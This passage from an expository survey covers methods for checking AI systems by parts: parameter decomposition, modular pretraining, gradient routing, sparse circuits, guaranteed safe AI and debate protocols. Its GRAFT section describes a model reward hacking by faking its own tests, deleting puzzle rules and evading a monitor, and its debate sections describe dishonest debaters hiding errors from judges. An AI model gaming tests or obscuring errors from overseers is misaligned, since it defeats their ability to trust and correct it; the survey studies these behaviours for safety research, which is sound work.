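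| Pieces kept | Prediction error | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces at full strength, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Important pieces, with the rest at random strengths | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Important pieces only, with importance applied in four ways | 2.94 to 3.02 | 8.0% to 11.8% |

The 82.4% figure shows that the pieces add up to nearly the whole network. This is necessary for separability but isn't evidence of it, because any set of pieces that adds up to the original matrix would pass the same test.

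The 26.9% figure is more informative because it shows that varying the unimportant pieces a good deal, in random combinations, raises the error moderately. So, on average, the pieces interfere with one another only a little. The percentage makes the increase look larger than it is, because the last part of training usually brings small gains, and the error rose by only 0.13.

When only the important pieces are kept, performance falls to that of a model about a tenth of the way through training. The short lists therefore leave something out, which the thousands of supposedly idle pieces must together contribute. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that they could easily have trained for a nearly perfect score, but that it would have meant less because a lookup table could achieve it too. They know of only one comparable figure. An autoencoder with 16 million entries recovered 10% when it replaced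 a single layer of GPT-4, whereas their method replaced the weight matrices in all four layers of a far smaller model.

The worst case looks very different. An opponent searched for the most damaging strengths for the unimportant pieces, and the researchers measured how far the model's predictions diverged from the original's:

| Steps of search | Divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
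| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

For comparison, a model that guessed evenly among all 50,277 tokens would diverge by at most about 10.8. After 160 steps, the altered model is much worse than that because it assigns high probability to wrong tokens. The opponent achieved this using only pieces that the method had classified as unnecessary.

Bushnaq and colleagues reply that complete robustness may be too much to ask, since the opponent can select idle pieces whose noise adds up instead of cancelling out as it normally would. If 10,000 idle pieces each add 0.01 or −0.01 at random, the total is typically about 1. If an opponent keeps only the positive half, it is about 50. The researchers suggest judging a decomposition by the removals that people would want to make. Someone who deletes a model's knowledge of biology is very unlikely to accidentally choose the exact set of pieces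 whose noise adds up on some unrelated sentence.

This is a fair answer for someone editing a model, but it explains less of the 40.2 than it might seem to. The researchers had already made the opponent use the same strengths for all 128 passages in the test, to stop it from exploiting noise in single inputs, and it still ruined the predictions. They say it is unclear whether the current decomposition is robust enough for explanations of single inputs to combine into an account of the whole model, and a safety argument would need them to combine this way.

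A commenter on the post in which Bushnaq and colleagues announced the work raised a different worry. The method looks for pieces that matter on few tokens, but the circuits behind deception or long-range planning might run much of the time in a model that used them. The reply was that the method can find constantly active pieces. The pair behind the previous-token behaviour matters on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens. But the method would have trouble separating several circuits in one layer if all of them ran on every token. This limitation matters because a safety case would benefit most from isolating broad dispositions. Emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow bad habit makes it misbehave widely, suggests that some of these dispositions affect many tasks.

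Changing individual pieces can alter the model's behavior in some predictable ways. Bushnaq and colleagues edited a single piece by hand so that the model completed emoticons with the letter "o". They chose an easy case, and a standard fine-tuning method did better. *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, a hackathon project on the same model, got better results when it restricted training to the one piece whose description mentioned only German.

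### A pass-or-fail test for classifiers

The test that Lee and colleagues propose for classifiers uses one component for each category. In a classifier of news stories, the component for sport decides only whether a story is about sport or something else. Each component is a cut-down copy of the original network, with the surviving weights unchanged, and the category whose component gives the highest score wins. In their experiments, a network passes if it meets three conditions:

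- The components together disagree with the original on at most 10% of hard inputs. These are the fifth of inputs on which the original's two highest scores were closest.
- No two components overlap too much. If S_i and S_j are the sets of units they use, then |S_i ∩ S_j| / |S_i ∪ S_j| is at most 0.5.
- Every component leaves out at least 30% of the original.

Components that closely match the original network's outputs are, on that basis alone, little evidence of separable mechanisms. One existing pruning method produced fourteen components that disagreed with the original on only 1% of hard inputs, but they overlapped by up to 99.4%, so they were in effect copies of one network.

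Lee and colleagues' evidence for a contrast between language and vision models is thin. BERT-small, a small language model, passed when it sorted encyclopedia entries into 14 categories, with 5.2% disagreement and a maximum overlap of 0.36. The same kind of model failed when it sorted news stories into four categories, with 21% disagreement. Two image classifiers of different designs failed in every version the team tried, because their components were faithful only when they overlapped almost completely.

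The researchers' explanation is that language classifiers keep the information about each category in a few dedicated units, while image classifiers spread it over features that many categories share. This may be right, but they also conclude that the outcome depends on the network's representations and not on the method of splitting. One of their own results suggests otherwise. When they started the search for the encyclopedia components from the size of each weight instead of from a uniform setting, disagreement rose to 12.7% and overlap to 0.92, so the network that had passed would have failed. So although a pass shows that a network can be split this way, a failure may only mean that the search was poor.

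The combination of 14 components passed, but an inspector can learn little about any one component from that result. The worst component disagreed with the original on 51% of its hard inputs, and the combination still worked because the scores of the other components made up for it. An inspector who checked that component alone would reject it.

The test also doesn't extend naturally to a model that writes text. Such a model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at every step, and a component for each token would be pointless because the danger comes from the combined effect of a long series of tokens. Lee and colleagues leave larger models to future work.

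### Larger models and a decisive experiment

Attempts on larger models have been partial. Bushnaq and colleagues mention earlier work that applied their previous method to one layer of GPT-2 small. In May 2026 they called the new method "more-or-less ready" for use on models people care about, but by early December no one appeared to have decomposed a complete larger language model. The self-repair studies cover models with up to 12 billion parameters, but they examine single circuits or chosen components and don't try to account for the whole network.

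A decisive experiment would test predictions. For two pieces u and v, the interaction is

I(u, v) = effect of removing both − effect of removing u − effect of removing v

Researchers could test for separable mechanisms by decomposing a model with billions of parameters, measuring single pieces and a sample of interactions, and then predicting the effects of removals they had never tried. These removals should include the sets that an inspector gets by joining explanations of different inputs. The model would have separable mechanisms, in the sense that matters for checking, if the predictions stayed accurate as the sets grew and a second decomposition from a different random start found the same pieces. The pieces could interact, but their interactions would have to follow a rule, such as the straight lines that Ahmad and colleagues found, because there are too many to examine individually.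 Even the 67-million-parameter model has about 50 million pairs of live pieces, and larger groups can also interact.

To support a negative result, researchers would also need a control network with known parts, such as one deliberately trained to be modular. If the method worked on the control but the interactions in ordinary networks stayed large and irregular, ordinary training probably doesn't produce separable mechanisms.

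How accurate the predictions must be depends on their use. Someone who wants to remove a model's knowledge of biology can tolerate an occasional wrong prediction. But a developer who claims that a model has no mechanism for deceiving its monitors must also rule out rare combinations, and the best current decomposition fails on those.

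## Can separable parts be built into a learned system?

Developers can choose a system's parts beforehand and build the system around them, instead of searching a finished network for parts. Some designs reserve a few of a network's weights for one subject, and the most ambitious replace learned behaviour with programs and proofs. The mildest changes take little effort but leave most of the network undivided. The more thorough ones take far more effort, or work only where somebody can state precisely what the system should do.

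### Confining knowledge to chosen weights

In ordinary training, any example can change any weight. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced a way to limit which weights an example can change, depending on what the example is about. The method blocks part of the example's gradient, which is the set of weight changes that backpropagation calculates for it. For example, developers can reserve some weights for biology, so that text about biology changes only those weights, and delete them later.

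Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, used a newer version of the method to remove biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. They reserve some neurons and attention heads in every layer, and treat three kinds of text differently:

| Training text | Reserved weights while the model reads it | Weights that learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | On | Reserved weights only |
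| Labelled as something else | Off | All the others |
| Unlabelled | On | All |

The second row trains the network to work without the reserved weights. The third row is included because no classifier labels everything correctly. In a smaller experiment with two languages, unlabelled text in the unwanted language still mostly changed the reserved weights, apparently because those weights had already begun to specialise.

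The method slowed the model's learning of everything else by 6%. To test whether the biology knowledge was gone, Shilov and colleagues retrained the model on biology text. It needed 92 million tokens to catch up with an ordinary model. Models that had never seen the labelled biology text needed 85 to 92 million, while a model that had learned biology and then gone through a standard "unlearning" procedure needed only 13 million.

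Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, built several removable parts into one network, a method they call GRAM. Each layer has a large core block of neurons and a small module for each restricted subject. The layer's output is

h_out = E_core(h_in) + Σᵢ mᵢ Eᵢ(h_in)

where E_core is the core block, Eᵢ is the module for subject i, and mᵢ is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. Text on a restricted subject always trains its own module but trains the core only some of the time. During general text, a randomly chosen module is sometimes on, so the core learns to work with or without it.

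The team trained a model with 800 million parameters and modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. It nearly matched five separate models, each trained on a different selection of subjects, using a fifth of the computing. Virology performance stayed the same when the researchers switched on all four modules, a combination they had never used in training. Small add-on adapters, trained one subject at a time, interfered with one another in the same test. So a test of one GRAM module seems to stay valid when the others are present, a property Gössler and Sifakis call composability.

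GRAM also works better than data filtering when labels are missing. When half the training data had no labels, the GRAM model without its modules predicted restricted text as well as an ordinary model does after 60% of its training, compared with 85% for a model trained on filtered data. At this scale, much of a model's ability to predict virology papers probably comes from general skill with language, so a figure of 60% doesn't necessarily mean the removal was poor. The gap between removed and retained subjects widened as the models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, though the team trained only one model at each of the two largest sizes.

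These results measure how well a model predicts text, not how much it could help somebody make a virus. Nobody yet knows whether the separation survives the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Virology overlaps with ordinary medicine, so a clean division may not exist. A capable model might also look up or work out the knowledge it lacks. Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the work, has not used GRAM in any production model and is not sure it ever will.

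GRAM could support a safety case based on what a model cannot do, since an inspector could conclude that a copy without the virology module knows little virology. But the inspector would learn almost nothing about the core, which is as monolithic as any other network.

### Confining a bad habit

The most dangerous faults may be behaviors, such as deceiving an overseer, and developers can't sort training text by behavior as they can by subject. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested gradient routing on reward hacking, where a model earns a high score in a way its developers did not intend (*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*).

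In one experiment, an 8-billion-parameter model received arithmetic puzzles and had to return both a solution and a program to test it. The model could cheat by returning a test that always passes, by deleting the rule that each number may be used only once, or by swapping in an easier puzzle. A monitor caught only the first kind of cheating.

When the researchers penalised what the monitor caught, the model stopped using fake tests but deleted the rule in about 26% of its answers. Their own method, GRAFT, does not change the score but adds two sets of neurons to the model. Answers that the monitor flags train only one set, and all other answers train both. The model kept cheating during training, using fake tests in up to 38% of its answers. After the researchers removed the set trained on flagged answers, cheating of every kind fell almost to zero, and the share of puzzles the model solved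 was about 16 percentage points higher than before training. When they instead trained both sets on all answers and then removed one, the model still cheated about 22% of the time.

The experiment is weaker evidence of separation than it looks. With GRAFT, the model never took up the kinds of cheating that the monitor misses, probably because fake tests already earned full marks, so there was little undetected cheating for the removable neurons to absorb. Some experiments with a much smaller model did include undetected cheating throughout training, and GRAFT reduced it there too. But Ward and colleagues warn that the method fails if what the model learns from detected cheating doesn't carry over to the undetected kind. Models trained with GRAFT also often solved fewer tasks than a model trained with penalties.

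A larger test trained a 32-billion-parameter model on recordings of other models' coding work, half of which contained cheating. When explicitly told to cheat, the GRAFT model cheated on none of 99 tasks, while a model trained only on honest recordings cheated on about 30% of them. Without that instruction, most of the methods produced little cheating and GRAFT had no clear advantage. Each method had only one training run.

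### Why mixture-of-experts models only look modular

GRAM's modules resemble the experts in a mixture-of-experts model, a design that many large language models now use. Each layer has many small blocks of neurons, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. The open model Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 experts in each layer and uses eight at a time. In GRAM, people decide which text trains which module, whereas a router learns its choices along with the rest of the network. Training usually rewards the router for using all the experts about equally, but it does not reward the router for giving each expert a function that a person could name and check.

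Studies seem to disagree about whether the experts specialise. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, compared nine subject areas in three models and found that all nine relied on largely the same experts. The overlap averaged about 0.87, where 1 means identical sets. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, studied one of the same models, Qwen3-30B-A3B, and found that its experts were highly specialised. They trained sparse autoencoders on three layers, calculated how much each expert contributed to each feature, and found that between 85% and 93% of the features came mainly from one or two experts. For example, one expert handled Java and Android code, and another handled code for web pages.

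Both findings can be true. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) argues that experts perform narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in the typesetting language LaTeX. *RouterInterp* (2026) suggests that each expert covers a scattered set of very small topics. If so, a law question and a chemistry question could need many of the same experts. The overlap figure may also be somewhat too high, because it comes from the router's choices at the last token of each multiple-choice question, where questions on different subjects may look alike.

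Even when an expert has a narrow task, examining it helps little in checking everything a model does with chemistry, because that work is spread over many experts. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) concludes that we should not expect routing to follow human categories unless training includes an explicit objective for it.

Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) added a constraint of this kind in *EMO*. Their router first chooses a pool of experts for each document, and every token in the document has to use experts from that pool. Documents on similar subjects come to share pools, even without subject labels. The team trained a 14-billion-parameter model this way, then kept only the quarter of its experts most relevant to a given subject. Its test scores on that subject fell by about 1 percentage point, while those of a standard model fell by about 10.

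The complete model scored 42.8% on a broad knowledge test, compared with 42.4% for the standard model, but only 12.0% on school mathematics, compared with 13.9%. So this kind of modularity made the model only slightly worse overall, at least in a fairly small model.

The test shows that the chosen experts are enough to handle a subject. A safety claim would often require showing that the remaining experts can't handle it without them. Wang, Bhagia and Min suggest switching off biomedical experts where there is a risk of misuse, but they didn't test whether this would also remove the biomedical knowledge. They also retrained a group of 32 experts separately and put it back into the model. The complete model improved, but not to the level the group had reached alone, so the group's score did not fully carry over to the complete model.

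### Networks with few connections

A more drastic approach is to remove most of a network's connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI did this with small models that write Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero, which left about one weight in a thousand in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has few connections, so the network is less able to spread one task across many neurons or use one neuron for many tasks.

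The researchers tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, or set of connected neurons and channels, that could do it. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. The quotation-mark circuit had nine connections and still worked when the researchers froze everything outside it at average values. Deleting only the circuits' few components badly damaged performance, whereas in ordinary networks self-repair often hides the effect of such a deletion.

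One circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. In simplified form, it calculates

s = (1/n) Σₜ bₜ

where bₜ is 1 if token t is an opening bracket and 0 otherwise, and n is the number of tokens so far. If s is above a threshold, the model closes two brackets. Anyone who reads the formula can see the mistake. A long list makes n large and s small, so the model should close too few brackets, and a stray opening bracket in an earlier comment should make it close too many. Both predictions were correct, and the long-list trick also fooled ordinary models of similar ability.

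A check by parts needs this kind of understanding, but sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the best models. They also had trouble keeping circuits readable in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) still lists this as a challenge. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) used models with about 416 million parameters, but its sparsest version set 90% of the weights to zero, leaving about 42 million nonzero.

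Sparsity makes individual weights easier to explain, but most of the nonzero weights in sparse models are still unexplained. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) removed single weights, had a language model describe when each one mattered, and tested the descriptions on new text. About 15% of the nonzero weights in the OpenAI model and about 10% in a second sparse model had a reliable short description, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary models.

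Developers could limit the drawbacks of sparse models by using them only to help understand ordinary ones. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with connections that translate activity between them. Changing a "quotation mark type" channel in the sparse model changed the ordinary model's output as expected. They suggest doing this for one important behaviour at a time, such as deception, but they have shown it only for simple features of code.

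### Bounded services

Developers could also leave each network undivided and split the work among many networks. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) objected to the common picture of advanced AI as a single rational agent pursuing its own goals. He proposed "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems, each performing a limited task. AI research also consists of tasks, so services could automate it, and some could develop new services as people needed them. The collection could eventually do anything a general agent could, without containing one. Drexler accepted that people would build agents, but in a 2018 talk at the EA Global conference, also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, he described them as products of the system and "not central" to it.

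This arrangement would make checking much easier. A translation service has a clear purpose, and its developers could test it separately and give it no access to anything else. But Drexler's proposal is an argument about what is possible, and it includes no experiment measuring how much such a division would reduce performance.

Competition may favour integrated agents even if bounded services could do the same work. Somebody has to define what each service receives and returns, and each handover can lose information, as it does between the modules of a self-driving car. An agent that sees a whole project can notice that a budget problem affects the design, and can act without waiting for a person to connect the steps. If customers pay for speed and convenience, companies that sell integrated agents will tend to win. Better coordination between services would weaken this objection, but a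 system that plans and coordinates an entire project starts to look like an agent itself.

The agents in use in 2026 only partly fit Drexler's forecast. Companies sell them as products for particular jobs, and AI is taking over AI development task by task. But a typical agent is a general-purpose model with instructions, tools and permissions for the job. A coding agent and a medical assistant may run on the same weights, as may all the agents in a team. The boundaries between these services are therefore in the software around the model. Engineers can enforce limits on what a coding agent may access, but those limits don't remove any knowledge of viruses from the model. Removable modules such as GRAM's could restore some of the separation Drexler expected, because a company could run its coding agent without the virology module.

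### Proofs about a model of the world

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple and colleagues, describes a family of approaches that would give AI systems a quantitative safety guarantee. Each needs three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which states what must or must not happen;
- a verifier, which checks that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

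If π is the AI system, W the world model and φ the specification, one form of the guarantee is

P_W(π violates φ) ≤ ε

where ε is the largest risk that people will accept. The TaxiNet calculation is a small example. Its table of perception errors and its equations for the aircraft's motion form the world model, the limits on position and heading are the specification, and the program PRISM is the verifier.

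This approach divides the evidence into parts that different people can check. Aircraft experts can examine the world model, regulators can debate the specification, and programmers can check the verifier. If all three are correct, the guarantee follows logically. The network that chooses the actions does not need separable parts, but without them it may be very hard to prove anything useful about it.

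The world model only has to cover the effects that matter to the specification, and where possible it should overestimate the danger. For example, a car's world model could assume that a pedestrian may run in any direction at any moment. This removes the need to predict what pedestrians will do, but a car that must be safe under this assumption might hardly move in a city.

Small errors in a world model can also add up. Suppose its probabilities are wrong by at most δ at each step. Over T steps, the real risk can be as high as

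ε + Tδ

If ε is one in a million and δ is one in ten thousand, the limit after 1,000 steps is about 10%, and the proof has lost nearly all its value. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, adds that accurate predictions are not enough for safety, because errors also enter through observation, memory, planning and action. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn world models that can be formally analyzed. It cites work in which researchers could measure a learned model's error, but the complete system is still only a proposal.

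For some tasks, engineers could work out what algorithm a network has learned, write it as an ordinary program, prove that the program meets a specification, and use it in place of the network. The bracket circuit's formula is short enough to write as code, and an attempt to prove the code correct would fail and expose the mistake. But each circuit that Gao and colleagues studied in detail took a researcher about a day to understand, and they had chosen simple ones. Once engineers have a specification for closing brackets, they may also find it easier to write a correct program from scratch, or to have an AI system write one with a proof.

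In 2026, AI systems proved several long-standing mathematical conjectures in Lean, so people can trust the results without trusting the models, as with Claude Code's proofs for the drone. Each line of a proof follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule, and a correct line stays correct wherever it appears. A monolithic system can therefore produce work that can be checked part by part.

A famous conjecture comes with a precise statement that mathematicians agreed on long ago, so they only have to confirm that the version in Lean is equivalent. Most uses of AI have no such statement, and it is easy to write a bad one. For example, if the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The specification also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input. A specification for "Help this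 customer without doing harm" would need far more conditions, as well as a world model that covers people.

The AI system also must not control the specification. In the arithmetic puzzles that Ward and colleagues used, the model supplied its own test and learned to fake it. A theorem-prover can't earn credit this way as long as someone else chooses the statement to be proved.

The 2026 results in mathematics therefore remove one objection to guaranteed safe AI, that proofs would be too laborious to write. They help much less with the world model and the specification. The approach looks most promising for software with exact requirements, such as compilers and file formats, and for machines in controlled environments.

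### Finding out what modularity costs

In existing results, building in separable parts takes anywhere from 6% more computing to 1,000 times as much, but the methods that add little computing separate the parts much less. It would be useful to train two large models on the same data, one of them with removable modules, and give both all the training that a commercial assistant receives. Researchers could then measure how much extra computing the modular model needed to match the other. A company might accept a few percent more for a model that it could sell to more customers or defend to a regulator, but it would not accept 100 times as much.

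The researchers would also have to show that the parts were still separate at the end. They could predict the effect of removing each combination of modules and then test the predictions. Outside teams could try to restore a deleted ability with far more data than the 512 passages Roland and colleagues allowed. If the ability returned much faster than in a model that had never had it, at least part of it had been stored outside the deleted module.

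A test for habits should include faults that the model commits during training and the monitor misses. GRAFT would pass if removing its neurons also eliminated those faults, in several training runs and in long tasks. Wang, Bhagia and Min have released their model, so anyone could now delete its biomedical experts and measure how much biomedical ability the rest of the model keeps or can relearn.

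Guaranteed safe AI needs a different test, since its main uncertainty is whether people can write adequate specifications and world models. Teams could be asked to write both for systems that had accidents after deployment, without being told what went wrong. If a proof based on their work would have ruled out most of the accidents while still letting the systems do their jobs, the approach could extend well beyond mathematics. If most of the accidents came from effects the teams had left out, better provers would not help.

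## Can hard judgements be split into easier ones and recombined?

When nobody can write an exact specification for a task, someone has to judge the work, for example whether a business plan is sound or whether an agent behaved honestly. Debate and iterated amplification depend on splitting such a judgement into smaller ones that people can make reliably. In experiments so far, this has worked best for tasks made up of separate questions with a clear rule for combining the answers. It has often failed when the answer depends on how the pieces fit together. A dishonest debater can also split a false claim in a way that hides the error.

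### The factored cognition hypothesis

Factored cognition means breaking difficult thinking into many small, mostly independent tasks. *Factored Cognition*, by the research nonprofit Ought, illustrates the idea with a thought experiment. A person has 15 minutes to answer a question and can hand parts of it to 100 fast copies of themselves. Each copy also has 15 minutes and can call on 100 more. Three levels down there are a million copies, and none of them needs to know the original question. Ought asked which tasks such a group could and could not do.

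In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano state the factored cognition hypothesis in terms of arguments. They suggest that for much of what an AI model knows, there is an argument whose every step a person can understand. The argument may be extremely long and may not resemble how the model reached its answer. They consider this plausible but do not claim to have shown it.

Even if the hypothesis is true, a safety check also requires people to notice when a step is wrong while seeing only that step, and somebody to combine their verdicts correctly.

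### Judging film reviews one step at a time

Ought (2020) tested this with reviews by the film critic Roger Ebert. An expert read a review and wrote a claim about it, which they had to be at least 90% sure was true or at least 90% sure was false. The expert then argued for the claim using subclaims, each supported by short quotations. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine each step.

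Participants had not read the review, and each judged one step without seeing the others. Some saw a subclaim with its quotations and estimated how likely it was to be true. Others saw the main claim with its subclaims and estimated how likely the main claim was to be true if all the subclaims were. At least four people judged each step. Under the composition rule, a claim passed only if all its steps did.

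The analysis covered 2,722 judgements and 49 claims, 24 of them true and 25 false. People who saw only the main claim did no better than chance. With subclaims and quotations, the most successful version of the method accepted 10 of the true claims and one of the false ones.

That version depended on settings that Ought chose after seeing the data. It used almost the lowest estimate anyone gave for a step, and passed the step if that estimate was above 23%. With a less unusual setting, which passed a step if its 25th-percentile estimate was above 50%, nine false claims passed and 12 true ones failed. Participants disagreed widely about the same steps, so the result varied greatly with the settings. Adding a level of subclaims made no clear difference. When people judged the main claim directly from quotations, the best settings accepted nine true claims and two false ones.

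The method caught some errors. Participants rated a step very weak in nine of the false claims, compared with one of the true claims. But in eight of the nine false claims that passed, people had overlooked missing evidence. One such claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had reached the world despite a ban in China. Its subclaims were that the film made political statements and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread. In fact the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. The second expert couldn't point out the error, which lay in the step from the subclaims to the claim, because quoting a review can't show what it leaves out.

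Other errors came from reading a quotation out of context. A claim that a film was about high-school activists cited the words "rich kids" and "slumming brats", which the reviewer had used for immature adults. If q is the quotation, t the full review and S the false claim, Ought describes such cases as

P(S | q) > 0.6 but P(S | q, t) < 0.1

The participant who found the claim likely may have judged the quotation correctly, but that judgement no longer held once the quotation was put back into the review. These cases therefore fail the second condition for checking by parts. Some true claims failed for a similar reason. A reviewer can make it clear over a whole paragraph that a film is good without saying so in any one sentence.

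The experiment was small, and Ought's own staff wrote the claims, choosing ones that suited this kind of argument. The results show that people can catch some false claims this way, but not that they can do so reliably.

### Errors that neither debater can find

Ought's participants judged every step. Debate is supposed to avoid that work by having the opposing debater pick out the false subclaim, so the judge checks only the path that debater chooses. This requires the debater to know which subclaim is false.

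Barnes and Christiano tested debate by having people argue about physics problems, and fixed several weaknesses in the rules. For example, dishonest debaters made ambiguous statements and later chose whichever meaning suited them. The new rules let an opponent question a saved copy of the debater, which doesn't know what has happened in the debate since it was saved. In the experiments, a teammate played the copy. Barnes and Christiano did not find a fix for what they called obfuscated arguments, in which both debaters know that an argument contains an error but neither can find it.

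One of their illustrations uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. Suppose Alice, debating Bob, says it is prime. A fast test shows them both that she is wrong, but it doesn't reveal the factors. Alice argues that no number from 2 up to the square root of RSA-2048 divides it, and splits that range into ten parts with a subclaim for each. Exactly one subclaim is false, the one for the part containing the smaller prime. To identify it, Bob would have to factor RSA-2048, which he can't do. If he guesses, he has a one in ten chance of being right. Alice then splits the part he chose into ten again. After six rounds, the chance that he has guessed right every time is one in a million, and about 300 rounds remain.

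A judge might see through this example after learning that factoring is much harder than testing for primes. Another of their examples gives the judge less to go on. Alice wants to defend a false claim F. She picks some statement A that both debaters consider 50% likely, and argues for A and for "if A, then F". One of these must be false, but nobody knows which. She defends each of them in the same way, using two more uncertain statements, B and C. Writing ⇒ for "implies", she now has four subclaims:

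1. B ⇒ A
2. (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A
3. C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)
4. (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F)

Together the four subclaims would prove F if all were true, but exactly one is false, and each has a 25% chance of being false. Every further level doubles the number of subclaims, so after 20 levels there are about a million, still with a single error. A judge who checks one will almost certainly find it true, just as in an honest argument. Bob can only say that there must be an error somewhere, and a dishonest Bob would say the same about an honest argument.

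Barnes and Christiano thought that a debater could build such an argument for every physics question they were studying, but they had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the errors. Honest arguments looked similar, since they were also long and a mistake in almost any step could ruin them. A judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a step to favour the honest side.

They concluded that people can trust an argument only if checking steps at random would expose it when it is wrong. The argument has to be either fairly short or built so that its conclusion is wrong only if many steps are. They believe that many important decisions have no such argument. An expert may be justifiably 90% confident because of long experience, but unable to write down reasons that a layperson could check. Amplification has the same weakness, because a person may split a question into subquestions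 that the model can't answer.

### Asking for probabilities

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed the rules so that Bob no longer has to find the error. Alice, the prover, splits the claim and chooses where the debate goes next. Bob, the estimator, only says how likely each subclaim is to be true. The debate runs as follows:

1. Alice says whether the main claim is true, and Bob gives the probability that it is. Alice earns a small reward if her answer matches one that a program draws at random using Bob's probability.
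2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how the truth of one depends on the truth of the others.
4. The program draws a set of answers from these probabilities and works out what they imply for the claim. Alice gains if this differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she named, and loses if it differs in the other direction. Bob's score is always the opposite of hers.
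5. Alice chooses one subclaim, and the debate returns to step 2 with that subclaim and Bob's probability for it.
6. At the bottom, a person judges the remaining claim, and the program scores Bob's last probability against that judgement.

With k rounds left, Alice's reward is

(1/ρ)ᵏ × a × (v − p)

where p is Bob's earlier probability, and v is 1 if the drawn answers make the claim true and 0 if they don't. The number a is 1 if Alice said that p was too low, −1 if she said it was too high and 0 otherwise. The constant ρ is normally greater than 1, so later rounds count for more.

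Suppose Alice obfuscates, and exactly one of her ten subclaims is false. Bob says that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. He therefore gives each subclaim a 90% probability and the main claim, which needs all ten, a probability of zero. The zero matches his opening estimate, so Alice gains nothing from the comparison. To gain in the next round, she has to choose a subclaim for which 90% is wrong in a direction she can predict. She doesn't know which subclaim is false either, so on average she gains nothing in that round.

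The method has two guarantees. Soundness means an honest Bob can stop a dishonest Alice from gaining on average, even if she obfuscates. Bob can consult copies of Alice, so he can use anything she could work out about the subclaims. Completeness means an honest Alice can beat any Bob, however powerful, if she knows the answer to every subclaim and her argument is stable.

An argument is stable if small errors about the subclaims cause only small errors about the conclusion. Suppose each subclaim, taken by itself, has a chance of at most ε of getting the wrong answer. The argument is ρ-stable if, for every such set of errors,

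P(wrong conclusion) ≤ ρε

Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider the claim that most studies support a drug, when two thirds of the studies found it effective. Errors would have to affect a quarter of the favourable studies at once to overturn the claim. In the worst case errors coincide this way, and ρ is 4 regardless of the number of studies. A proof with 100 steps has a ρ of 100, because each step could have a 1% chance of being wrong, with exactly one step wrong each time.

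The protocol's rule against obfuscated arguments therefore also defeats correct arguments in which everything depends on every step. If Alice presents a correct 100-step proof, Bob can say that exactly one step is wrong but he doesn't know which, and give each step a 99% chance of being right. Alice may know that every step is right, but she can only show that his 99% for some step should have been 100%. Her guaranteed reward in a debate with d levels is 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, which is far too small to train on when ρ is 100.

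Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical claims in Lean and use this kind of debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. The first part looks practical, because AI systems can now write very hard proofs in Lean. But the suggestion doesn't cover long chains of informal reasoning, such as an engineer's argument that no sequence of faults can disable the brakes.

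In July 2026 they corrected the definition of stability. The old definition used conditional probabilities, the chance that a subclaim is wrong given the answers to others. The new one uses marginal probabilities, the chance that a subclaim is wrong when considered by itself. If exactly one of 100 steps is wrong, each step has a 1% chance of being wrong when considered by itself. But if the other 99 are known to be right, the remaining step is certainly wrong. Bob's estimate is therefore close to the truth by the marginal measure and far from it by the conditional one. The protocol carries only the marginal probability into the next round, so Bob's error can go undetected if it is small by that measure. The corrected condition is harder to meet because it has to hold even when the errors depend on one another.

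An unstable argument makes the method less useful but not unsafe, since soundness doesn't require stability. But if debaters make an argument stable by collecting several pieces of evidence for each claim, safety requires the evidence to be independent, which the protocol doesn't check.

The proof of soundness also shows only that a good strategy for Bob exists. The procedure that constructs it needs the correct answers at every step, so nobody can run it, and training would have to find the strategy some other way. The limit on Bob's computation includes a factor of 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims in each split. This factor is about a billion for ten subclaims, although the computation actually needed could be lower. The paper contains no experiments.

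All of this assumes there is a rule for combining the answers. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), a related paper on more efficient protocols, makes this assumption explicit by supposing a simple rule that all parties accept before the debate begins. For a proof, the rule is that every step must hold, but nobody has written down a rule for deciding whether a film review is favourable.

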